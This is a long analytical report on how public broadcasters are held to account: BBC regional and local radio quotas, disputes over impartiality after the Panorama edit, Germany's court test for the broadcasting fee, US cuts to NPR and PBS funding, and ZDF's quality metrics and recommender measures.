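The consultants Oliver & Ohlbaum also found that the Communications Act 2003 had significantly helped production in Scotland, through both the quotas and the terms of trade it introduced between broadcasters and producers. Angus Robertson, then Scotland's culture secretary, cited average growth in commissioning spending of 5.5 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate spending doubles in 13 years, although some of the growth may be inflation and some might have happened without quotas.

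*BBC Commissioning on track to spend £100m in nations* (Considine, 2026) reports that almost 70 per cent of the BBC's network television hours qualified as regional in 2025-26, well above the quota of 50 per cent. The nations and English regions also received 59 per cent of its commissioning spending on network television. A broadcaster that only wanted to comply would have stopped well short of 70 per cent. But those hours were counted using the same three tests, so the figure does not show whether the tests are sound.

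### Attempts to repair the rules

The BBC announced a stricter standard of its own in May 2025. Kahn reported that it will commission a new regional production for its networks only if it is confident that the producer will invest at least 70 per cent of the budget locally "and/or" draw significantly on local programme-makers and crew. Because the standard counts only local spending and crew, a production can no longer use crew from elsewhere outside the M25 to help it qualify as Scottish, as *The Traitors* did. But the "and/or" allows a production to miss the spending figure and rely on its local crew, and the BBC had not said how it would measure "significantly".

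Rhodri Talfan Davies, then the BBC's director of nations, acknowledged that an office alone could determine a show's nationality in "a small number of cases". But a small number of shows can fill many hours, as the snooker did. He also promised annual progress reports and warned that commissioning cycles can last three years. The BBC may therefore still be showing programmes in 2028 that were commissioned under the old approach.

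Ofcom updated its guidance for titles broadcast from 1 January 2026, as part of its work on the Media Act 2024, but the dispute continued. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with Screen Scotland regarding The Traitors* (2026) summarises a letter in which Screen Scotland told a parliamentary committee that the BBC could comply fully while bringing little economic benefit to Scotland. Screen Scotland wanted the quotas reformed, and it also wanted the BBC to move commissioning jobs and senior management out of London. Moving these jobs would change who chooses the programmes, which no definition of a regional production can do. The BBC already aims to have 40 per cent of its network television commissioners outside London by 2027.

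Further research for Screen Scotland, by Diffley and Solid Media, followed in October 2026. Considine (2026), in *Screen Scotland reports concerns on regional quotas*, describes broad support for keeping the quotas but little confidence in how they work. Production companies, freelancers and academics complained of ambiguous criteria, limited visible enforcement and self-reporting by broadcasters. The research gathered opinions, some from people who would gain from tougher rules, so it is better evidence of distrust than of how often gaming occurs.

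Smith responded that regulation should focus on outcomes such as lasting Scottish suppliers, skills and sustainable jobs. These are closer to the quotas' purpose, but they make poor licence conditions because a production company may take years to succeed or fail, for reasons unrelated to the BBC. It would be more practical to keep the enforceable quota and publish outcome figures beside it, such as how many Scottish crew members found work each year. If the hours rose while those figures stayed flat, Ofcom would have a reason to revise the tests.

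### Six local radio stations

The local radio case began with the simpler question of whether the BBC had broadcast the hours it reported. Each of its local stations in England had to provide 4,954 hours a year of original, locally made programmes, according to RadioToday's *BBC seeks change to local radio sharing rules*. That is about 13 and a half hours a day. Some programmes shared with neighbouring stations counted towards the total.

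David Lloyd, a former regulator and a co-founder of the commercial station Boom Radio, believed that the BBC had missed the quota in 2024-25. He complained to the BBC in October 2025, because Ofcom normally considers such complaints only after the BBC has dealt with them. According to *A question of quotas* (Stanley, 2026), the BBC rejected the complaint based on an internal audit that turned out to be flawed. Lloyd took his complaint to Ofcom in March 2026.

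Ofcom had already told the public that it had "closely scrutinised" the BBC's figures. When asked what this involved, it explained in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), dated 15 April, that it had used its formal powers to obtain each station's total of local and shared hours, then checked whether the totals reached the quota. They did, so it concluded that the BBC had complied. This kind of check detects a shortfall only if it appears in the broadcaster's own totals, so it can't detect one hidden by a miscount.

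Ofcom reversed its conclusion on 19 November 2026, in a letter to Talfan Davies, by then the BBC's deputy director-general. RadioToday's *Ofcom refuses sanctions over six BBC local radio failures* (2026) reports that six stations had missed the quota by between 0.5 and 2.7 per cent. The largest shortfall was 133 hours, or about two and a half hours a week. The BBC had stood by its original figures until Ofcom's review exposed the errors, and its records were so weak that Ofcom had difficulty establishing the extent of the inaccuracies. The BBC has acknowledged six failures, but there may have been others.

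Stanley, a former BBC journalist, suspects repeats were the cause, perhaps an hour here or there while other stations were live. The BBC called the shortfall "technical and accidental" and said it had changed its tracking systems. Nothing published so far contradicts that, but the BBC had failed to report changes correctly before, when it made cuts at BBC Radio Foyle in Northern Ireland. Ofcom found a licence breach over those cuts in 2024.

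Ofcom expressed "serious concerns" and asked for written evidence that the improvements were working, but took no enforcement action. Lloyd contrasted the length of the complaints process with the lack of a penalty. RadioToday pointed out that Ofcom had fined the community station Big City Radio £1,200 in 2024 and Salaam Radio £400 in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because those stations had different obligations and had broken them repeatedly, but the BBC still had little financial reason to find its own mistake.

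### When the definition of local changed

While Lloyd's complaint was under way, the BBC asked Ofcom to change which shared programmes counted towards the quota. Under its proposal, they would count unless stations broadcast them between 6am and 2pm on weekdays. The BBC argued that this would let it make more local programmes when more people were listening. It had a point, because the quota counted a late-evening hour the same as a breakfast hour. Ofcom approved the request in December 2025.

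Christie (2026), a member of the National Union of Journalists, gives a less flattering account in *Where did the promised programmes go?* Christie writes that the BBC had already introduced a Sunday afternoon programme for the whole of England, which would have put most stations in breach without the new definition. An evening music programme from Salford now counts as locally made for BBC Tees in Middlesbrough, on the other side of the Pennines.

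In its application, the BBC said it "would plan to" increase its Saturday breakfast programmes from 17 to 19 and its Saturday daytime programmes from 19 to 21. According to Christie, the extra programmes never appeared. In September 2026 the BBC instead announced that it would halve the number of Saturday shows between 6am and 2pm. Christie is a committed opponent of the cuts, and the BBC may have made its proposal before its finances worsened. But the new definition was binding and the extra programmes were only a plan, although Ofcom could have made them a condition of its approval.

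### Which audit catches which failure

When bad records lead an organisation to report a false number, an auditor can expose the error by recounting from the original evidence. For local radio, this means checking schedules and recordings to decide which hours qualify. Ofcom has asked much smaller stations for such evidence. When it found the community station Meridian FM in breach in 2023, one failing was that the station could not supply two hours of recordings. The recount has to be thorough, because a shortfall of 0.5 per cent is only about 25 hours a year and a sample of a few days could easily miss it. It should also be independent. People tend to check a failing figure more closely than a passing one, so mistakes in an organisation's favour can survive without any dishonesty.

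Even a perfect recount can miss strategic gaming, because the reported number may be true. The spot check on *The Traitors* corrected a mistake about where the talent was and confirmed that the series met the necessary thresholds. It could not show whether the series had done enough for Scotland to deserve to count toward the quota, because the rules did not test for that. Detecting gaming requires evidence beyond what the rule measures. Oliver & Ohlbaum found such evidence by comparing two broadcasters with the same obligations and by counting how many sports episodes met two tests in Scotland itself. Payroll records would be even better evidence, because they would show how much Scottish workers earned from each production.

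None of this establishes intent. The BBC might have chosen London companies to meet its Scottish quota cheaply, or because its commissioners already knew and trusted them, and the data would look the same either way. Internal emails might show which reason applied, but Ofcom does not need to prove a motive before tightening a failing definition.

Both kinds of audit can miss a change of definition. If a new rule counts more shared programmes as local, a station can report more local hours without making any more programmes, and a recount under that rule will confirm the increase. Calculating the figures under both definitions for a few years would reveal the effect. For BBC Tees, it would show how many local hours come from Middlesbrough and how many from the Salford music programme.

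## Who may judge a public broadcaster

Ofcom could settle the argument over local radio by counting the hours again, without judging the programmes. Impartiality is harder to assess because it requires judging the content. If no outsider may do that, a public service broadcaster judges itself. But an outsider who also controls its funding or senior appointments can punish coverage they dislike, and editors may change their coverage before anyone threatens them.

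Britain, Germany and the United States have all had disputes since 2025 over who may judge a public broadcaster. In Britain a committee inside the BBC did most of the judging, in Germany the courts did, and in the United States the president and Congress did.

### The edit in *Panorama*

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary called "Trump: A Second Chance?" It included a 12-second clip of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before rioters stormed the Capitol. The clip joined remarks made nearly 55 minutes apart, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). It sounded as if Trump promised to walk to the Capitol with the crowd and immediately went on to talk of fighting "like hell". The documentary then showed the Proud Boys, a far-right group,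 marching.

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, was then an external adviser to the BBC's Editorial Guidelines and Standards Committee. He told MPs that he watched the programme and missed the splice (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). But he thought the programme featured too many of Trump's opponents, and he asked for someone to look into it. David Grossman, a former BBC reporter who did research for the standards committee, found the splice and reported it in January 2025. BBC News defended the splice in May. Nobody had complained about the programme, so the standards committee did not pursue the matter.

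Prescott left that summer and later sent the BBC's board a 19-page memo. When he concluded that the board was not taking it seriously enough, he also sent it to Ofcom and the culture department. It leaked to the *Daily Telegraph* in early November. On 9 November Tim Davie, the director-general, and Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, resigned. The next day Samir Shah, the chair, apologised in a letter for giving the impression of "a direct call for violent action" (BBC News, *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*). By then the BBC had received more than 500 complaints.

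Trump sued the BBC in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Jeffrey Kuntz, a federal judge appointed by Trump, allowed the defamation claim to proceed. Kuntz found that Trump had plausibly alleged "actual malice", meaning that the BBC knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He dismissed a second claim, under a Florida consumer law, because the documentary was not commercial speech. He has not ruled on whether the BBC defamed Trump, which the BBC denies. Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) adds that another judge has ordered Trump to give evidence by 11 December, though that date could change.

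The court will decide whether one clip defamed one person, a much narrower question than whether the BBC is impartial. The size of the claim could still affect the BBC's journalism. Nation.Cymru's *BBC's editing guidelines can remain unaltered in wake of Trump edit* (2025) converts the $10 billion claim to £7.5 billion, or about two years of licence fee income. Even if the claim fails, editors may think about it the next time they cover a politician who is likely to sue.

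### The memo as an audit

Prescott took most of his evidence from the BBC itself, relying on Grossman's internal reports and quoting them at length. According to The JC, the largest section concerned the BBC's Arabic service. Others dealt with the US election, Gaza and transgender issues.

The example Prescott cared about most was a story about car insurance. To launch its fact-checking service, BBC Verify, the BBC reported all day on its bulletins that insurers charged people from ethnic minorities more because of their ethnicity. Grossman found that this was untrue. This audit finding is hard to fault, because the BBC had made a factual claim that anyone with the data could test.

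The memo is much weaker as a picture of the BBC's output. Prescott left out that Grossman, in his 20-page report on the election, had called the coverage "generally excellent". He told MPs that he had written a "call to action" and had deliberately concentrated on faults. That is reasonable for a worried adviser, but a list of faults doesn't show how common they are. MPs heard, for instance, that BBC Arabic was apologising for about two articles a week. It is difficult to say how bad that is without knowing how many articles it publishes or how often comparable services correct theirs. Caroline Daniel, the committee's other external adviser, pointed out that Grossman's reports were quick research to inform a discussion and were never meant to be comprehensive.

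Rupa Huq, a Labour MP, objected that the choice of Trump, transgender issues and Gaza as subjects reflected the concerns of one side of politics. She asked whether the committee had considered a 188-page study by the Centre for Media Monitoring, which criticised the BBC's Gaza coverage from the other side. Robbie Gibb, a member of the committee, replied that it had never looked at outside reports in that way. Prescott said in defence that the whole committee had chosen nearly all of Grossman's subjects and that nobody knew in advance what he would find. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging a particular report, but it doesn't answer Huq's objection, because a committee won't find errors in the coverage of subjects it doesn't investigate.

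Replying to the memo, Shah said the BBC had acted on many of the problems by restructuring the Arabic team, publishing corrections and appointing new editors to oversee standards. The BBC took down the insurance story within six days of the committee having the full facts, and later gave staff more training in statistics. Prescott considered this inadequate because nobody had traced how the story got past so many editors. He was clearly right that the response to the *Panorama* edit was inadequate. The committee had known about the edit for ten months, and Shah conceded that it should have pursued the matter in May.

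The committee's membership helps explain why it did not. According to Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump*, the five members were Shah, Davie, Turness, Gibb and Caroline Thomson, a former BBC executive. Two of them, Davie and Turness, were responsible for the journalism under examination. The government appoints five of the BBC's 13 board members, including the chair, so the committee was open to pressure from politicians as well as management.

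Gibb attracted the most suspicion. He had been Theresa May's director of communications, and Boris Johnson had put him on the board. He is also a friend of Prescott's. The Media Reform Coalition's *BBC governance needs urgent and radical reform* repeats reports that he was instrumental in Prescott's appointment, while Prescott says he answered a public advertisement and faced a panel of four. Gibb told MPs he had spent 25 years as a BBC journalist and had once complained about a report on a train strike because it left out the union's side. Shah vouched for his fairness. Nothing in the hearing showed that Gibb had slanted any coverage, but someone who distrusted him had no way to check.

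Defenders of the BBC saw these events as a campaign against it. The broadcasting union Bectu (2025) told ministers that the BBC was "not above reproach" but was a cornerstone of British democracy. Prescott himself told MPs that he did not think the BBC was institutionally biased.

### The commissioned reviews

The BBC has a slower way of examining its impartiality, the thematic review, in which outside experts assess its coverage of a whole subject. It began commissioning these after Nicholas Serota's 2021 review of its editorial culture. The first covered tax, public spending, government borrowing and debt. The board ordered it in March 2022, after a group of economists complained about reports that compared the government's finances to a household's.

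Michael Blastland, a journalist, and Andrew Dilnot, an economist, carried out the review. Press Gazette reported that they interviewed BBC staff and outsiders, and commissioned a research company to study audiences. They found plenty to praise, but also "gaps and assumptions" that could make output appear to favour a political position, partly because too many journalists did not understand basic economics. According to BBC News' *Review of BBC economic coverage finds concerns but no systematic bias*, these faults leaned both left and right, which made a charge of systematic bias hard to sustain.

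The reviewers had a great advantage over Prescott because they looked for causes across a whole subject. A presenter may think it is common sense that government debt is always dangerous, and a complaints unit that handles one programme at a time may never notice this assumption. In Mainly Macro's *Fiscal reporting at the BBC* (2023), an economist who had long criticised media coverage of the subject welcomed the report and thought that coverage would improve a lot if journalists followed it.

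It is less certain whether they did. Prescott recalled a recommendation that presenters should ask guests who call for more spending what they would give up to pay for it. He asked whether editors would check this after each programme, and was told that everyone at the BBC had read the report, but nobody he then asked had read it. Shah disputed this, saying that Dilnot had spent a long time explaining the findings around the newsroom. The BBC could easily have settled the question by taking a random sample of interviews from before and after the review and counting how often presenters asked about the cost.

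The BBC (2024) approved a plan to act on the findings of its second review, on migration, and asked the standards committee to monitor progress. Madeleine Sumption, who led the review, continued to advise BBC journalists for another year. The board still chooses the subjects and the reviewers, so the series has some of the same weakness as Grossman's research, although publication allows outsiders to dispute the results.

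### New rules for the committee and a new Charter

Thomson reviewed the standards committee after the resignations and concluded that executives had not acted "quickly or decisively enough" over the edit. Youngs and Glynn reported in *BBC overhauls editorial committee after Trump speech row* that the board had removed its own chair and the head of news from the committee. Thomson became the committee's chair, and Gibb stayed on as a member. She had already told MPs that the committee had turned into "a bit too much of a debating chamber" and needed something closer to an audit function to track whether agreed actions had happened. On BBC Arabic, managers had done a good deal without telling the committee or the board. The new committee was due to meet for the first time on 11 March 2026, according to BBC minutes (2026).

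Peter Johnston, the BBC's director of editorial complaints and reviews, went through the memo point by point. He concluded that the *Panorama* edit was the "key unresolved issue", that the BBC had dealt with the other issues, and that its editing guidelines did not need to change. He was probably right about the guidelines, which already prohibited misleading edits. But the BBC was again relying on one of its own officials to clear it of everything else in the memo, which was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted the BBC.

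These changes reduce management's influence over the committee but not the government's influence over the board. Any change to the government's influence is a matter for the next Charter, which will set the BBC's governance, regulation and funding from 2028. The government published a Green Paper, a consultation document, in December 2025 and received more than 110,000 responses, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. As of early December 2026, the government had not published the White Paper with its decisions.

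The British Broadcasting Challenge, a coalition of campaigners, wants a permanent BBC that is free from government influence. A permanent charter would end the regular renegotiation of the BBC's existence, during which the BBC has good reason to avoid annoying ministers. Davie said he left when he did partly so that a successor could shape the coming review. Even under a permanent charter, ministers would still have a say over the board and the licence fee unless the new charter removed those powers too.

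Parliament's committees have concentrated more on money. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) urged the BBC to find new sources of revenue and warned of "managed decline". The Media Reform Coalition thought the MPs' proposals fell short of what the crisis required. In the House of Lords, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026) argued that any new duties must come with enough funding, or with an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere. This also matters for auditing, because a broadcaster with more duties than it can afford will always be failing at some of them, and its opponents can choose which failure to publicise.

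### What a German court would need to see

German households pay a broadcasting fee whether or not they watch or listen. A woman from Bavaria refused to pay, arguing that public broadcasters did not provide the diverse and balanced programmes that justified the fee. On 15 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the fee would breach the constitution only if the broadcasters' overall output grossly failed to provide diverse and balanced content and opinion over a prolonged period. The court sent the case back because lower courts have to examine whether the output has failed in this way (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*).

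The test covers the output of all the public broadcasters together, so a claimant can't win with a list of slanted talk shows. One channel may make up for another, and a more balanced month may make up for a one-sided one. The claimant has to show a lasting pattern, over at least two years according to Particle News' *Germany's Top Administrative Court Upholds Public Broadcasting Fee With Performance Condition*. In practice this requires a systematic study of a large sample of programmes, which would cost far more than the fee. Broadcasters' own measurements, such as those of the national broadcaster ZDF, might provide some of the evidence, but people who refuse to pay are unlikely to trust them.

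Willemer, a lawyer for people who refused the fee, thought it was common knowledge that the broadcasters had breached their duty. In remarks published by Das Blättchen (2025), he complained that they treated the fee as payable whatever they delivered, and their constitutional freedom over programmes as licence to do whatever they liked. The October ruling partly supports his side, because it establishes that the duty to pay does depend, in extreme cases, on what the broadcasters provide. But it also requires his side to prove the breach.

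Nobody seems to have met that standard yet. On 23 February 2026 the administrative court in Ansbach, Bavaria, dismissed two suits against the fee and rejected the argument that poor programmes amounted to a failure of the constitutional remit (*Rundfunkbeitrag, Rechtmäßigkeit eines Festsetzungsbescheides*, VG Ansbach 2026). The judgment also deals with when a court must investigate such a claim itself. This could matter a great deal in later cases. German administrative courts have a duty to establish the facts, so a claimant who triggered that duty would no longer have to produce the whole study alone.

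The German approach protects editorial independence well. Judges do not negotiate the fee or choose a channel's director, and no minister can start a case because of a particular news broadcast. But the approach can detect only gross failures, so a broadcaster could neglect one region or body of opinion for years and remain well within the law.

### The power of the purse

At the other extreme, President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 directing US federal agencies to stop funding the two main national public networks, National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). The order was titled "Ending Taxpayer Subsidization of Biased Media" (WTTW News, *Trump's Move to End Federal Funding for NPR and PBS Was Unconstitutional*). It stated that the networks' viewpoints did not matter, only that neither portrayed current events fairly (Michigan Public, 2026). It gave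 no test by which either network could have shown that its coverage was fair. In July, Trump signed a package, passed by Congress, cancelling about $1.1 billion intended for public broadcasting.

NPR and three Colorado stations challenged the order, and PBS brought a case too. On 31 March 2026 Randolph Moss, a federal judge in Washington, permanently blocked it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government had conceded that the order singled out the networks because of the content of their reporting. Moss called this "all but dispositive" (quoted in Abdur-Rahman 2026, *Social Media Helps Gibson Dunn Capsize Trump's EO Against NPR*).

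The government's best argument was that nobody has a right to a subsidy and that it may choose which speech to fund. According to Radio Ink's *Judge Strikes Down Trump's 'Unconstitutional' NPR Funding Cuts*, Moss agreed that a government can fund its own speech and set the limits of its programmes. But a government may not use funding to punish private speakers for their views, and this order excluded two organisations while leaving every other public broadcaster eligible.

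The ruling did not restore the money that Congress had cancelled. It may allow the networks to receive grants from individual agencies again, such as the $23 million for educational television that the Department of Education withdrew in May 2025. When Moss ruled, Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump's executive order to end federal funding* (2026) described an appeal as likely.

A president who withdrew money from two networks for alleged bias lost in court, while a cut to the whole system remained in place. Supporters of the cuts argue that taxpayers should not have to fund reporting with a liberal slant, and an elected legislature may legitimately decide what taxpayers fund. But the cut was a poor remedy for bias. It took money from stations that nobody had accused of bias, and DW reported that rural stations suffered badly. It also gave NPR and PBS no reason to improve their coverage,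 because doing so would not have brought the money back.

### Can impartiality be counted?

Applying the German test practically requires counting, and the American order would have benefited from some figures. The usual method is content analysis, in which researchers define categories, such as the party of each guest or the cause given for each death, and apply them to a large sample of output. If the rules are clear, another team can repeat the work and get similar results. Counting can reveal patterns that no single programme shows, and it can show that an accusation is weak as easily as it can show that the journalism is.

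Prescott's memo describes a dispute where an agreed test would have helped. A group of historians called History Reclaimed had watched four or five BBC programmes and suspected that producers chose less expert historians for their more controversial quotes. The BBC accused the group of cherry-picking. Both sides could have agreed on a definition of expertise, such as having published research on the period, and applied it to 50 programmes picked at random.

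Deciding what to compare the count with is harder. For party politicians, Gibb described the BBC's general approach as looking at past and present support over two electoral cycles. In November 2025 Reform UK led the polls but had only a handful of MPs. Suppose a party has 30 per cent support in the polls and 4 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. In an hour of party interviews, it would get 18 minutes if time were divided by poll support and 22 seconds if it were divided by seats. Both figures would be accurate, and the dispute would be about which one is fair.

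Equal treatment can also mislead. Prescott had expected *Panorama* to examine Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, just as aggressively a week later. Cameron Thomas, another MP, replied that nobody had found Harris to have played a part in a riot. If two candidates have different records, accurate programmes about them will contain different amounts of criticism, and a rule requiring equal amounts would favour the candidate with the worse record.

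The *Panorama* edit was misleading because it joined two passages from far apart in Trump's speech as if he had spoken them together. According to Thomson, BBC News argued that the clip conveyed the gist of the speech because Trump had used the word "fight" 15 times and had talked about peace only once. Those counts may well be correct, but counting words in the full speech cannot show whether an edit makes separate passages seem continuous.

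Software can now classify far more material than people can. Sentiment analysis, for example, uses an AI model to score the tone of language. Gibb was interested in using it for a planned review of Middle East coverage, especially to examine claims that the BBC had described Palestinian casualties in dehumanising terms, but he warned that the method was not well regarded. A report about a bombing will sound negative whoever writes it, and someone still has to decide which words are dehumanising before a model can detect them. Gibb preferred questions of accuracy, "where you can really nail it". His preference is understandable, but a broadcaster whose reports are all accurate can still be partial in what it chooses to cover.

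A review of the BBC offers a sensible way to divide the work between counting and judgement. Morrison and Banatvala's *Independent Thematic Review of portrayal and representation of the UK* (2026) set out to assess whether the BBC depicts the United Kingdom's communities accurately and authentically. ArtsJournal's *Representation and portrayal at the BBC* (2026) explains that the reviewers separated representation, or how often people from a group appear, from portrayal, or the roles they have. The reviewers could count representation, but for portrayal they relied on judgement, supported by interviews, a large audience survey, complaints and their own viewing. Eastern Eye argued that nobody can scrutinise claims about representation without the data. A count can show that a group or an opinion is scarce, and reviewers can then watch the programmes and decide whether there is a good reason.

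Complaints from both sides are a poor substitute for either method, because a broadcaster that made serious errors in both directions would also receive them. Huq recalled that Davie used to cite such complaints as reassurance about the BBC's coverage of Gaza.

### Safeguards for the judge

A judge of impartiality needs protection from the broadcaster and from the government. The most important protection is to keep the finding separate from the penalty. Trump's order declared two networks biased and cut off their money in the same document, and Trump was himself a frequent subject of their reporting. In Germany, a claimant brings the evidence and a court assesses it, but only the Federal Constitutional Court could strike down the law that imposes the fee. An auditor of the BBC could likewise publish findings and require a reply without any say over the licence fee.

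If several bodies choose the auditors, no single government can fill the panel with its allies. Fixed, non-renewable terms remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. Managers should give evidence but not vote on their own output, a principle the BBC only partly adopted in December 2025. The director-general is ultimately the BBC's editor-in-chief, so excluding the head of news from these judgments does not by itself exclude management.

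Excluding everyone with ties to the broadcaster would also exclude people whose experience helps them find problems. Grossman spotted the splice because he knew the material from covering the election. Prescott had missed it, and so had Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP who questioned him at the hearing. An independent panel with no experience of broadcasting might miss it too. A mixed panel could use former insiders to find problems and leave the verdict to people who had never worked at the broadcaster.

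Auditors can guard against their own biases by choosing what to examine before they see it. They might pick some weeks of output at random and add subjects nominated by critics with opposing views, such as the Centre for Media Monitoring and History Reclaimed. They should then publish the whole report, including the praise, with the broadcaster's answer. If the BBC had published Grossman's election report in January 2025, readers would have seen both the praise ("generally excellent") and the splice, and BBC News would have had to defend the edit in public ten months earlier.

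## How German broadcasters measure value and test recommenders

German courts largely leave it to people who refuse to pay the broadcasting fee to prove that public programmes have grossly failed. But the media treaty, an agreement between the German states, also requires the broadcasters to produce evidence about themselves. It required them to report every two years on the quality and quantity of their services. An amendment in force from July 2023 revised these duties and required the broadcasters' supervisory boards to set quality standards and a standard procedure for checking them. ZDF, the national television broadcaster, built a measuring system called the ZDF-Compass for this purpose. ARD, an association of nine regional broadcasters, relied on a different mix of evidence. Both also run recommenders on their streaming services and measure them with what they call public value metrics.

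### The four levels of the ZDF-Compass

ZDF draws the Compass's four levels as concentric circles. In this model, people must use a programme and find it good before it can inform or entertain them, and they will then accept the fee. The table gives one indicator for each level, with targets from ZDF's *Bericht gemäß § 31 Abs. 2 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2023), its report to the state parliaments.

| Level | Example of an indicator | Data source | Target for 2023-24 |
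|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Share of the population that ZDF's channels and services reach each month | Audience measurement | More than 85% |
| Quality | Whether people consider ZDF a credible source of information | Surveys | Keep agreement at a high level |
| Impact | Whether people agree that ZDF helps them to understand the world better | Surveys, including ZDF's own panel | Measure agreement for the first time |
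| Acceptance | Whether people agree that ZDF is worth its €4.69 a month | Surveys | Measure agreement for the first time and take steps to raise acceptance |

The €4.69 is ZDF's share of the monthly household fee, which was €18.36 in 2025 and 2026, according to KEF (2026), the commission that assesses the broadcasters' funding needs.

Some of the other targets were specific. ZDF wanted the public to rank it first or second in 24 of 32 genres, and it promised audio description for all its prime-time drama. The impact level had no such figures, so ZDF could miss a target for reach but had no measurable target for informing people. That was reasonable in the first round, because nobody had measured impact before.

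Part of the survey data comes from ZDFmitreden, an online panel that ZDF launched in July 2023 and hoped to expand to 50,000 members. Members receive a questionnaire about once a week and are not paid. ZDF weights the answers by characteristics such as sex, education and place of residence. This can correct for an excess of graduates on the panel, but not for an excess of people who like ZDF. If young men are underrepresented and the only ones who join are fans of ZDF, weighting gives those fans more influence on the results.

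### Who decides whether a programme informed anyone

In *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, Riemann (2025) studied the system while ZDF was still developing it. Riemann read public and internal documents and interviewed seven people in early 2024: five from ZDF's management and staff, one from the youth service funk and one outside expert. None of them was a programme maker, so the study is much better evidence of what managers intended than of how the Compass affected programmes.

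Most of the value indicators rely on users' opinions. The indicators for education, for instance, are survey questions about whether people learned something, understood connections or felt encouraged to think further about a subject. A journalist's or scientist's view of whether the programme is educational matters less. Some of the experts Riemann interviewed doubted that individuals can always judge quality or social effects. The BBC's old impact surveys had the same weakness.

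Some of ZDF's indicators do not depend on viewers' opinions. ZDF counts awards, subtitled programmes and projects for new talent, and it uses AI software to record the sex and age of people on screen. But these counts do not show how programmes portray people, and Riemann's interviewees recognised that the Compass covered this too little.

The managers had reasons for trusting the audience. A consultant to ZDF's boards called the change "the biggest culture shock of all", because people at ZDF tended to assume that whatever they made was quality. The same consultant liked the Compass's "brutal user perspective" because it stopped ZDF from constantly comparing itself with ARD. These are fair points, because a broadcaster that everyone pays for should not be the only judge of whether it serves them, and professional standards can become an excuse for ignoring people who have stopped watching.

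Managers also wanted to agree targets with each editorial unit in advance. A senior executive warned that without agreed targets, a unit can "cherry pick the number that has just developed positively". If a programme has ten independent indicators, each as likely to rise as to fall by chance, the probability that at least one rises is 99.9 per cent, so a unit that chooses its measure afterwards can nearly always report progress.

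Fixed targets don't determine what should happen when indicators disagree. The only stated priority Riemann found was within the usage level, where watch time and reach come first. The four levels have no stated weights relative to one another. If a history series loses a tenth of its audience while more of its viewers say they learned something, ZDF can't tell from the Compass whether the series is doing better or worse. Units would lobby over the weights in any formula, but without one, viewing figures are likely to decide the question because they are available quickly, while surveys take time and money.

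This tendency was already visible in the Format-Compass, a version for single programmes. Editors and managers agree whom a programme is for and whether it should mainly inform, educate, entertain, advise or convey culture. They then choose usage measures to match. The pilot left out the quality level, partly for simplicity and partly because ZDF lacked the data. Riemann points out that this omission is especially awkward for political programmes, whose value to society is hard to capture in other ways. One manager expected staff to keep starting conversations with "Our show didn't perform today". Programmes that do badly could lose their place in the schedule, so the omission could matter if it continued beyond the pilot.

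Sascha Hölig, a media researcher who advised ZDF's Television Council, its main supervisory board, said the full Compass had so many figures that it was not always easy to tell what each one showed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF’s Self-Regulation Declaration*, he also criticised the general questions about trust. People may believe every fact in a bulletin and still distrust the choice of facts or the way journalists interpret them. A single credibility score can't distinguish between these complaints, although an editor would respond to them differently.

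### ARD's alternative and the new law

According to Riemann, ARD relies more on content analysis and on turning journalistic standards into measures. Such an analysis might count how many reports use more than one source or explain the background, without asking viewers anything. It detects programmes that misinform people, even if people like them, but it can't show whether anyone watched or understood a carefully sourced report.

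In practice, the two broadcasters differ only in degree. ARD (2025) reported that information programmes made up 44 per cent of the output of its main channel, Das Erste. It also reported that 78 per cent of people thought ARD provided reliable, high-quality reporting, which is the kind of opinion measure ZDF uses. ARD used a traffic-light system to mark its own targets as achieved, partly achieved or missed. Its supervisory councils wanted measurable indicators tied to quality standards, and ARD said it used them where reliable methods existed.

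A reform of the treaty has since replaced these separate reports. It took effect on 1 December 2025, and REVOSax's *Siebter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), the text in Saxony's law database, requires ARD, ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio to develop measures that allow comparisons between them. The analyses must consider six criteria:

1. availability and accessibility
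2. use by the intended audiences
3. effects on users' opinion-forming and on public debate
4. balance and the range of subjects and opinions
5. the contribution of culture, education, information, advice and entertainment to the remit
6. innovation

The third criterion is an outcome, and a survey of whether people felt informed measures only part of it. The law also requires both quantity and quality of use, so reach alone is not enough.

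A new Media Council of six independent experts will evaluate the results every two years. The broadcasters' supervisory bodies choose four of its members and the leaders of the state governments choose two. Hartung, in *Die Qualität im Blick*, explains that the council cannot order changes. If it finds a failing, the broadcasters must discuss it, and the council assesses their response in its next report. This separates the finding from any penalty, but the council depends on publicity and the broadcasters' willingness to act.

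### Five measures for a recommender

In the Compass, ZDF had already said under quality that its streaming recommender should increase the visibility of content relative to the whole catalogue. It also promised to work out how to measure the variety that people actually use. In a 2022 talk, *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, ZDF's team acknowledged that there is "no easy way to directly measure values as such", so it translated them into measures it could calculate from lists of recommendations.

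**Coverage** is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to anyone:

coverage = items recommended to at least one user ÷ items available to recommend

**Novelty** is higher when a list contains programmes that the user is unlikely to have seen. A common formula uses p(i), the share of all users who have watched item i:

novelty = average of −log₂ p(i) over the items in a list

A programme that half of all users have watched scores 1, and one that only one user in 1,024 has watched scores 10.

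**Intra-list diversity** measures how different the items in one list are from each other:

diversity = average of 1 − sim(i, j) over all pairs of items in the list

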